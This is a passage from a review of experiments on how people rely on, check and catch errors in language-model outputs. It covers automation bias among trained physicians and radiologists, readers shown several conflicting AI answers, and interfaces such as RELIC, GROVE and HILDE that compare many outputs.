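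Rejecting more contradictory replies did not necessarily reduce mistakes, though. Chen and colleagues found that participants were right on 45.1% of questions when Theta's reply was coherent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself. The design made a gain very unlikely, because two of the four contradictory replies each person saw gave the right answer and two gave the wrong one. A participant would get two questions right by either accepting all four or rejecting all four. Being more sceptical of contradictory replies could improve a participant's score only if they could also tell which of those replies were wrong.

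The paper does not report accuracy for each video group, so it does not show whether the people who saw the machine video made that distinction better. In ordinary use, contradictory replies are probably wrong more often than coherent ones. If so, the same scepticism would be more useful there.

The contradictions did make people want to check. People spent 77 seconds on questions with contradictory replies, compared with 57 seconds on the others, and were about twice as likely to write down a follow-up question for Theta (43% against 22%). But they could not actually ask Theta these questions, and its replies contained no links to sources. An experiment that let people follow up their suspicions might have found a benefit that this one could not.

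The five-minute companion video changed beliefs only slightly, which also helps explain its lack of effect on reliance. People who credited language models with greater cognitive abilities did agree with Theta more often, with about 18% higher odds of agreeing for each extra point on the seven-point scale. In the first study, the video had raised these ratings by about half a point. Even if the belief directly caused the agreement, half a point would raise agreement only from 75.5% to about 77%, a difference this experiment could easily have missed. Seeing AI as human-like may therefore still contribute to overreliance.

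### Physicians with AI training

A short video is a weak form of teaching, but the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

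In this randomised trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 of these physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% did so. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

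Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors who graded the reasoning did not know which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed ones.

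These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the cases where it was flawed. That would be a serious loss in medicine, but they would still have diagnosed most of those cases correctly. Some may have spotted the error, and others may never have consulted ChatGPT.

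A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 58 trained physicians, also in Pakistan, on up to six cases each. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have either rejected some good suggestions or failed to get the best answers out of it. Trained physicians may therefore have rejected some good advice in this trial and accepted some bad advice in the other.

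All the physicians in both trials had received training, so neither trial can show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points to the flawed advice, or 30. The first trial shows that plausible errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of AI training that includes practice in critical evaluation.

### AI literacy and overestimating oneself

Users can also misjudge how well they perform with the system's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the US to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT-4o. Participants had to prompt it at least once per problem and could continue the conversation freely. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved.

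Participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems on average, but had solved 13. That was still better than the average of 9.5 in a large earlier sample who worked without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, so most people added little to the model's work.

Participants also overestimated ChatGPT, guessing after the task that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own on average, about four too many. The spread of the guesses shows that some people entered numbers above 20, which inflates this average slightly. Participants' overconfidence in themselves may therefore have been largely overconfidence in the system, since someone who copies most answers from a program they believe is right nearly 90% of the time will expect a high score.

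People who reported higher AI literacy, meaning more technical understanding of AI and greater ability to appraise it critically, were more confident in their answers but less accurate in judging their own performance. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems.

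This is possible, but nobody in the study was taught about AI, and participants rated their own AI literacy. People who think highly of their abilities would tend to claim more knowledge of AI and also to expect a higher test score. That alone could produce the correlation, even if learning about AI did no harm. The Rutgers survey described earlier found a similar gap between how well daily users believed they understood AI and how well they did on a test of AI knowledge.

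According to Aalto University's account of the published study, which grew to two experiments with about 500 people, most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, so they usually saw only one of the answers it might have given. This was despite the researchers' promise of extra pay to participants who judged their own performance accurately. Whatever participants knew about variable output did not lead many of them to ask again.

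Teaching people to reflect on their own thinking has not solved this problem either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment with 704 people, some of whom received feedback designed to prompt this reflection while they worked with an AI assistant. The feedback reduced how much thinking they handed over to the assistant, as the paper's full title states, but it did not make them significantly better at predicting their score on a final six-question test or at telling which of their answers were right. Participants underestimated their scores by between half a question and one question on average, so overconfidence is not inevitable.

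### Knowing how it works, when it fails and how to check

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better than knowledge of the AI. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

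| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the system's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the mammogram correctly. A hospital that tested the system only on cases it got right would conclude that a beginner could supervise it as well as an expert.

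The figures don't show how many wrong ratings the AI's incorrect suggestions caused, because radiologists would have misjudged some of those mammograms without AI. The comparison between experience levels is more informative, although researchers can't assign experience at random. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with 20 residents, found a similar pattern. More advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of automation bias. If half of the junior residents' decisions showed the bias, about 8% of the senior residents' decisions would. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

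An experienced radiologist can check a suggestion by looking at the image, without knowing how the program produced it or where it usually fails. But people don't always check when they can. Everyone who wrote a cover letter could presumably recognise a spelling mistake, and in Møller and colleagues' experiment anyone could have found the right answer by watching a few minutes of video. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Teaching people a quick check might therefore help more than teaching a thorough one they rarely use.

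Knowing when a system fails helps people decide where to spend that effort. The Marvin experiments showed that people can benefit from this knowledge when the failures follow a simple pattern. None of the studies in this section told people which kinds of question the system got wrong and then tested whether they caught more errors. A list of the kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong would be hard to write and could go out of date with the next version.

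The case for explaining how the system works is weaker. In the cover letter experiment, the explanation was associated with more errors. In Chen and colleagues' second study, it was associated with more scepticism about contradictory replies, but no demonstrated gain in accuracy. The facts about variation that bear most directly on checking are that a model can repeat the same error every time and that the second of two conflicting answers is no better than the first. Neither experiment taught these facts. A lesson on them would take a minute or two, and researchers could test it by giving people repeated answers and recording which ones they accept.

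## Experiments that show readers several answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested whether conflicting passages from an AI would lower people's opinion of it, and whether they would help people get the facts right. Each of 252 adults in the US or UK read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The researchers told everyone that the passages came from an AI assistant called Infomigo, and recorded which answers people accepted.

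### The Nobel laureate experiment

Before writing the passages, the team collected 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT 3.5 in September 2023 to study how a chatbot's answers differ. They did this by repeating questions, rewording them, or asking the chatbot whether its first answer was correct. In the most serious kind of difference, the two answers disagreed on the main point and gave different supporting details. In the mildest and most common kind, one answer was a paraphrase of the other. Other pairs agreed on the main point but differed in how many details they gave, or which ones. The experiment used only the most serious and mildest kinds.

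The researchers started with two ChatGPT replies, each naming a different country, and edited them to have parallel details. They then paraphrased each reply twice, so someone who read three passages naming the United Kingdom saw the same answer in three wordings. A separate group of 18 people read each possible sequence of right and wrong passages, for a total of 14 groups.

Participants named a country before they read anything, and they could not search for information. After reading, they answered three questions, which asked for the country, a supporting detail that depended on the country, and a detail that was the same in every passage. They also rated the AI's capacity.

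### Opinion of the AI and comprehension

People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity 0.16 standard deviations lower in the adjusted analysis, a small effect that was similar for two passages (0.18) and three (0.13). One participant complained that each passage gave a different answer, so there was no way to know which was accurate. Another found the reasoning sound despite the conflict.

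Participants also had their own explanations for the conflict. Some said the AI had become confused, and others said someone had programmed it with a database. Seeing the answers vary had evidently not taught them that the system draws its words at random. The belief in a database is common in surveys, and readers can hold on to it even after seeing the answers vary, because they can always suppose that the database contains conflicting entries.

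More surprisingly, the paper claims that conflict improved comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations. The gain was largest on the main answer (0.24) and smaller on the detail that depended on the country (0.15). Conflict had no significant effect on the detail that all the passages shared. Several participants said that the disagreement had made them stop and think. Lee and colleagues suggest that the disagreement was a "desirable difficulty", a term from research on learning for an obstacle that leads people to work harder and understand more.

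The "comprehension" score partly measures whether readers gave the correct answer. Someone who read only passages about Germany, understood them perfectly and answered "Germany" got the main question wrong. The score is therefore more relevant to oversight than an ordinary reading test, but a higher score need not reflect closer reading.

The evidence for the gain is weak because the gain appears only after statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, the averages for readers of agreeing and conflicting passages were about the same. That comparison is reasonably fair, since on average half of the passages were right in both sets of groups. The adjustment is meant to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share of passages that were right, but that share determines whether the passages conflict. They agree if all or none of them are right, and conflict otherwise. With two passages,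 a conflict always means that one is right and one is wrong, so no analysis can separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of that mixture.

### Two passages and three

In the adjusted analysis, conflict between passages improved comprehension for people who read two passages but had no significant effect for those who read three. The researchers then resampled their data to simulate AI systems that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Compared with a single passage, two passages slightly improved comprehension at every level of accuracy. Three passages slightly reduced it, but this effect disappeared as accuracy approached 100%.

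In theory, the third passage should be more useful than the second. Suppose that each passage is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two passages will both be right 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. A reader who picks at random when they disagree will be right 80% of the time, which is no better than reading one passage. A third passage breaks the tie, and a reader who follows the majority will be right 89.6% of the time:

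$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for why this didn't happen. Most readers of three passages seem to have chosen the majority answer, even when it was wrong. One participant felt confident about Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages". But the researchers point out that choosing the majority answer should help when the AI is usually right, so it can't explain why showing three passages did harm when the AI was highly accurate. They therefore suggest that three passages were too much to read, and that people skimmed. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure mental effort.

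Chance could also explain the result, because resampling adds no new people. If an AI is right 98% of the time, all three passages will be correct 94% of the time. Nearly all the simulated readers of three passages would then be copies of the 18 people who actually read three correct ones, and nearly all the simulated readers of two passages would be copies of another 18 people. A few careless participants in one group could produce the whole difference.

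The paper recommends that designers show one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. This threshold is only a starting point for further tests because it comes from one question and small groups.

### Who changed their answer

The paper's figures on changed answers are more informative about oversight. They cover the participants whose initial answer differed from the one most of their passages gave.

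| What they read | Changed from a wrong answer to the right one | Changed from the right answer to a wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two passages that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three passages that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When nothing contradicted the AI's answer, 36 of 38 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 18 of 19 switched from the right answer to a wrong one. One passage persuaded almost everyone, so further passages that agreed with it could add little.

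When three passages disagreed, 71% of people followed the majority when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. These rates were 24 and 26 points lower than among people who saw no contradiction. Disagreement made readers more cautious, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad. Their comments suggest this was because some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, while others chose the one that fitted what they already believed. Fluency did not help because the right and wrong passages were nearly identical apart from the country named.

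Some extra caution is justified, since answers that disagree are more likely to be wrong. But these subgroups are small. With 11 of 16 people following a wrong majority, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%, so a real difference between the two kinds of advice could have gone unnoticed. The figures also leave out everyone who read two conflicting passages, because there was no majority to follow, so they don't show whether people accept fewer errors with the two-answer display that the paper recommends.

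### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found much the same pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *More Isn't Always Better*. They recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to make 50 predictions each. Some predicted from a short profile whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each prediction, participants gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

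The advisers were simple programs called decision trees, and OpenAI's GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but the trees made mistakes on different cases. The experiment therefore resembles consulting several different models more than asking one model the same question repeatedly.

Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one when predicting income (73.7% of final answers were right, compared with 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68%, compared with 64%). The difference for reoffending was not significant, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The benefit from three advisers contrasts with Lee and colleagues' result, possibly because participants here read short explanations and made a simple two-way choice, while Lee and colleagues' participants compared three passages of up to 180 words. If so,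 the amount of text may matter more than the number of answers.

Tsuchiya and Baba also recorded how often participants switched to the majority answer of a three-member panel when their first predictions differed from it. The table shows the results.

| Task | Right majority, all three agreed | Right majority, one dissented | Wrong majority, all three agreed | Wrong majority, one dissented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
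| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much less willing to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, their willingness fell 44 points when the majority was right and 39 when it was wrong. On the other two tasks, it fell 22 or 23 points when the majority was right and 33 when it was wrong, so dissent may have helped people a little to tell right advice from wrong. But when a panel split and the participant had initially disagreed with the majority, the final answer was right only about half the time.

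People's accuracy rose after they read advice from a panel of five when four advisers agreed, but not when the panel split three to two. Some participants wrote that the disagreement had confused them, while others were content to count votes.

### When variety looks like knowledge

Disagreement between an AI's answers doesn't always lower people's opinion of it. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at their university one GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, ten answers to the same question. Participants saw ten answers twice, once as plain text and once with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. The researchers told them to imagine they had asked the question ten separate times. Each person considered one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser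 than Saturn, how to balance work and life, or a logic puzzle.

The number of answers had no significant effect on participants' ratings of trust, human-likeness or workload. With only 19 participants, however, the study was likely to detect only a large effect. Most participants came from computer science programmes, and the group had little tendency to see human qualities in machines or nature, so the display had little of that tendency to reduce. The study does not establish whether displaying several answers lowers trust or leaves it unchanged. It also did not compare how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

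The interviews are more informative, although each view came from only one or two people. One participant, who had read ten accounts of the light bulb's invention, called the system "really knowledgeable" but admitted that some of the facts might not be true. Another trusted the system more when it gave several answers, because they could always find something they approved of. With a factual question, this lets readers pick the answer they already favour, though it may be a sensible way to use advice on work-life balance. Two participants thought that variation made the system seem more human, one of them because a person asked the same question ten times would also give different replies.

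A participant given the logic puzzle reacted the opposite way, concluding from the conflicting answers that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". The type of question probably explains much of this contrast. A reader may see ten accounts of an invention as parts of a larger store of knowledge because each can add a detail, but ten conflicting solutions to a puzzle with one correct answer can't all be right.

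Some participants also took agreement among the answers as a reason to trust them. One who saw ten answers about Jupiter said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. Another inferred that the model must be confident and might be drawing on a reliable source or database. The answers about Jupiter were right, but ten matching wrong answers would have given these readers the same reasons for trust.

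Swoopes and colleagues warn that a wrong answer may come up more often than the right one, as happened with their own puzzle. In the puzzle, Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are each the youngest in theirs. Olive has a sister and the other two have brothers, so Clarissa must be the one with an elder brother. Yet of the ten GPT-4 answers reproduced in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira, though two of those eight go on to explain that it is Clarissa. A reader who counted the opening sentences would choose Keira by eight to two, while one who followed the reasoning would see that the oldest child can't have an elder brother. Current models would probably solve this puzzle, but the example shows that several answers can help or mislead readers, depending on whether they check the arguments or only count the answers.

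### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Readers can also look for signs of error within a single answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested three such signs in two studies. In the think-aloud interviews described earlier, 16 people each used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions. They accepted its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

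The interviewers then asked everyone to try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer. Only 3 of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT had given the right answer on the second attempt. Confidence changed much more often, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8. One reason people gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

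Varying answers prompted some useful checks. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions about the individual facts. Unlike the readers of prepared passages, this participant could question ChatGPT about the conflict.

The second study was a controlled experiment with 308 US adults. Each answered eight difficult questions with help from Theta, the invented assistant that Chen and colleagues later used in their own experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants accepted Theta's answer. The last two columns show how many final answers would be right, based on those rates, if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 80% of the time.

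| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final answers right (Theta 50% right) | Final answers right (Theta 80% right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

With no explanation or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed. Adding an explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

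The last column shows that the best display depends on how often the system is wrong. If Theta were more accurate, explanations would be more useful, because they lead people to accept answers that would usually be right. People who accepted every answer would do better still, getting 80% right, but they would never catch an error.

Sources had this effect even though most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had links but didn't open any ended up with the right answer 24% of the time. Those who opened at least one did better, but still only 37% ended up with the right answer. People chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The links in this study led to real and relevant pages. Broken or irrelevant links might make a reply look more credible without helping anyone check it.

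The third sign was contradiction. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Participants accepted 69.7% of these replies, compared with 83.3% of the coherent wrong ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the researchers couldn't tell whether contradictions helped people detect errors or would have made them reject right answers just as readily.

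The contradictory replies warned readers of an error and also gave them the information to correct it. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Another said that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

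Chen and colleagues made the missing comparison by putting contradictions into right and wrong replies equally. Acceptance fell, but accuracy did not improve. Overall, participants accepted 70.7% of right replies and 79.7% of wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Contradictions seem to help most when the text also shows which statement is true.

### Prepared answers and newer models

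These experiments used few questions. Lee and colleagues asked one, Swoopes and colleagues asked four, and the contradictions in the first Theta experiment came from three. The results may therefore depend on something peculiar to the topic, such as how believable it is that Germany has the most laureates. The experiments also made errors far more common than they usually are in practice. Half of the passages about Nobel laureates were wrong, as were half of Theta's answers. People who rarely see a conflict might take it more seriously when they do, or they might have stopped looking for conflicts.

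Nobody seems to have repeated either of the multiple-answer experiments with a model released in 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues tested only contradictions within single replies, and Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees. If the newer models resemble the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested, a larger share of their errors will recur from one answer to the next, and readers of several answers will see fewer conflicts. In the Nobel experiment, nearly everyone who started with the right answer gave it up when nothing contradicted the wrong one. With better models, false reassurance may therefore become a bigger problem than confusion.

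Lee and colleagues' participants were not allowed to search, which may have hidden the main benefit of showing a conflict. In ordinary use, someone who sees both the United Kingdom and Germany as answers can look up the correct one in a minute or two. The participants could only decide which passage to believe, so the experiment measured how well people choose between conflicting answers, not how often people check after seeing a conflict.

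## Experiments on finding errors by comparing outputs

Readers of the Nobel passages had to decide which whole answer to believe. An easier task is to compare several answers and mark the claims on which they differ. A few experiments have tested this, usually with software that lines up the answers so that people don't have to remember them all.

### Photo descriptions for blind users

Many blind people use apps such as Be My AI to read labels, choose clothes or find out what is in a picture on social media. These apps run on models that accept images as well as text, and their mistakes are hard to notice without seeing the picture. Users already check for mistakes by trying several apps or asking a sighted person. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested whether software could make it easier to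 compare descriptions.

The researchers sent each image, with the same question, three times to each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), which gave nine descriptions per image. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the descriptions into single facts and grouped the facts about the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" would count as the same fact, and "an orange shirt" as a conflicting version of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then joined conflicting versions with "or" and noted which models had given each one and how often. The merged description of a room might mention a side table (three of three GPT runs, two of three Gemini runs) or a nightstand (one of three Claude runs).

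A final step condensed the merged description into a summary with three lists: agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned. For one photo of a living room, for example, Claude described the main piece of furniture as a bed, while Gemini called it an armchair or a couch.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people each judged descriptions of nine images. They heard a single description for each of three images, a list of all nine descriptions for each of another three, and the merged description with its summary for each of the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to name anything unreliable, including claims that were probably false, claims that the image could not confirm, and opinions. The researchers then checked the flagged claims against the images. In the table, "factual flags" exclude opinions and irrelevant comments.

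| Measure | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct factual flags (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False factual flags (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of factual flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged four to five times as many claims when they could compare descriptions, and their flags were at least as accurate. If they had become suspicious of everything, the share of correct flags should have fallen. The summary did a little better than the list, but the difference in the number of flags was not significant.

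This is a better result than in the Nobel experiment, where disagreement made people doubt right and wrong answers about equally. The task probably explains part of the difference. If one description of a chart gives a bar's value as 9 and another gives it as 12, at least one is wrong, so a person can correctly report the conflict without knowing which figure is right. Readers of the Nobel passages had to pick a country, so noticing a conflict was not enough.

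Participants cited a difference between descriptions for 97 of the 101 claims they flagged with the list and 112 of the 118 they flagged with the summary. With a single description, they had weaker clues, flagging 13 of the 24 claims for lack of detail and five for hesitant wording. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it never said "perhaps", although that chart was among the images that produced the most factual errors.

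Some false flags came from details that only some descriptions included. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because other models had left Romania out. A missing detail is much weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction, since nine descriptions of a crowded map will include different details.

### How much better did people get at finding errors?

Participants made 0.4 correct flags per image with one description and about 2.0 with the summary of nine descriptions. This rise exaggerates the improvement, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Chen, Iyer and Pavel did not count the errors that participants missed, so the share that participants found is unknown. If a single description held two errors on average and the nine together held ten different ones, participants would have found 20% in both cases.

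The summary could be useful even then. Someone who learns that the models disagree about the dose on a medicine label has reason to ask a sighted person, no matter which model they would otherwise have used.

The researchers also chose images they expected to be difficult, such as blurred photos, maps and images that raised questions of taste, so lower ratings of reliability were appropriate. The experiment doesn't show whether people would keep trusting accurate descriptions of easy photos if the models differed over trivial details. The researchers also asked participants to look for errors, which people may not do in everyday use.

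The results also cannot show how much repeated answers from one model would have helped, because the answers varied across three models as well as between repeated runs. Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of the same model, so three runs of GPT-4o alone would probably have exposed fewer mistakes.

### Turning outputs into a graph

Developers also have reason to compare outputs when they reword a prompt, because they need to know whether the new version behaves differently or the last answer was a fluke. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks and found that they mostly read through lists of outputs to get an impression. One had asked her husband and a student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to look for rare behaviour.

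The team built a display called GROVE that draws many outputs as paths through a single graph. The software first turns each output into a chain of words. It then merges words from different chains if they are similar enough in meaning and sit at similar places in the text. For most words, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} - \frac{|i - j|}{20}$$

where *i* and *j* are the positions of the two words in their outputs. The software merges them if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5, unless the merger would create a loop. Two words with a similarity of 0.8 would merge if they were four places apart (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) but not if they were seven places apart (0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45). For very common words such as "the", the software compares the neighbouring words instead.

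GROVE draws a word that appears in many outputs as a large node where their paths meet, and the paths separate where the outputs differ. It draws each output as one continuous line because a reader who could switch freely between paths might put together a sentence the model never wrote.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain scrolling list in three online experiments. Participants acted as game designers and read short descriptions of invented monsters and places. Everyone used both displays, but some people ran out of time on one of them, and the researchers excluded those people from the comparison.

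| Task | People compared | More accurate with | Difference in accuracy (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 of 44 | List | 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) |
| Answer questions about two sets of 20 outputs | 40 of 40 | List | 10 points (4 to 16) |

The graph helped people judge how varied the outputs were, and they took about 11 seconds less per question with it, though the difference narrowly missed significance. The list was better for details, such as which name appeared most often or which of two prompts had probably produced a given sentence. One question in the second experiment asked people to find the output that didn't belong, the closest any of the three experiments came to testing error finding. The list's advantage on details is therefore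 probably more relevant to oversight than the graph's advantage on variety.

In all three experiments, participants said the graph gave them a better understanding of the range of outputs, but in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list. A developer who only asked users whether such a display helped them understand the outputs would have missed this.

For the first result, the researchers counted the set generated at the higher temperature as the more varied one. But the two temperatures differed by only 0.1, and a small sample at the higher temperature can happen to be less varied, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right about the outputs on the screen. The second experiment lost 18 of its 44 participants to the time limit, so its result may not apply to slower readers.

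No monster could be factually right or wrong, so these experiments measured how well people read variation, not whether they could spot factual errors. The graph also becomes unreadable when outputs are long or share little wording, which is true of many ordinary chatbot answers. Most participants liked the idea of combining the graph and the list, but the researchers did not test it.

### Highlighting and claim-by-claim checks

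A less drastic approach keeps the full text of every output and highlights what the outputs share. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built an interface that could mark identical phrases, mark words unusual for the set, or give matching colours to similar sentences at similar places in different outputs. They compared it with a plain list in a test with 24 graduate students.

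With nine versions of an email, the highlighting did not significantly change how long people took or how happy they were with the result. When students compared 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed significantly more differences between the two models with the highlighting than without it. They also worked longer, for 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8. The researchers suggest that the interface kept people engaged longer in a task that some pilot participants had found exhausting. Some of the gain may reflect the extra time. The study also counted the differences without grading their importance.

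Looking at many outputs can also reveal rare failures. In a case study with the same interface, a journalist saw that her prompt failed once in 50 attempts, which would have broken the web application she was planning. She might easily have missed it. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 33% in 20 outputs and 64% in 50. A developer would need 149 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

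For factual text, *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) describes software that checks each claim in a generated text against 20 more texts generated from the same prompt. Like Farquhar and colleagues' method for long texts, the software turns each claim into a question, but it looks for the answers in the other texts. A small bar above each key word shows how many of those texts support or contradict it. The reader can click on a birth year, for example, to see the alternatives before deciding what to keep.

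Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. All of them edited the text and looked at how the bars changed. When the evidence was mixed, some made the text vaguer instead of choosing one answer. Two changed his birthplace from the town of Leominster to the state of Massachusetts, because all the alternatives were in that state. Making the text vaguer is sensible when the reader can't resolve a conflict, but the Nobel experiment did not allow it. The study had no comparison group and the paper gives no count of errors corrected, so it doesn't show whether such a tool makes people more accurate.

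Participants also disagreed about claims that the other texts neither supported nor contradicted. Some deleted them, while others kept minor details. In a separate test on biographies whose claims human annotators had already checked, true claims often lacked support, so a reader who deleted every unsupported claim would lose a lot of accurate information. On average, only 56% of the other texts supported a true claim from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, compared with 16% for a false one. For ChatGPT, the figures were 63% and 28%. A tool that shows contradictions separately from omissions, as both RELIC and the image summary do, at least lets readers treat them differently.

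### Comparing versions of code

In *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025), some programmers reported asking for several solutions to a problem and comparing them. Programs can look alike but behave very differently, so comparing them by reading is hard. Two recent tools make the differences easier to see, and both improved accuracy in controlled tests.

In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tested a coding assistant that shows alternatives the model could have written at important points in a program. For example, when the model writes a line that scrambles a password before storing it, HILDE can highlight the method used, list others, and note that one of them is more secure. If the programmer picks an alternative, the model rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

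Eighteen people, mostly students, completed four programming tasks, some with HILDE and some with an ordinary assistant. When they used HILDE, they caught and corrected significantly more security flaws, and the code they produced had significantly fewer. The researchers chose tasks likely to make the model write insecure code, so the benefit in everyday programming may be smaller. HILDE also combines highlights, alternatives and written explanations, so the comparison can't show which of these features reduced the flaws.

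In pilot tests, users did not expect that changing one word would alter the code after it, although this follows from the way a model writes one token at a time. The researchers changed the software to match users' expectations more closely, rather than trying to teach them this. The software generated ten continuations and kept the one most similar to the original.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, went further and let people compare programs without reading them. Their tool, pick, works with notations such as regular expressions, which are short patterns that programmers use to check whether text has the right form. Such patterns are easy to get wrong. The paper opens with one that GPT-5 wrote for dates in day-month-year order, but the pattern puts the month first, so it rejects 31-12-2025. Almost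 anyone would notice the mistake on seeing that date rejected, though few would notice it by reading the pattern.

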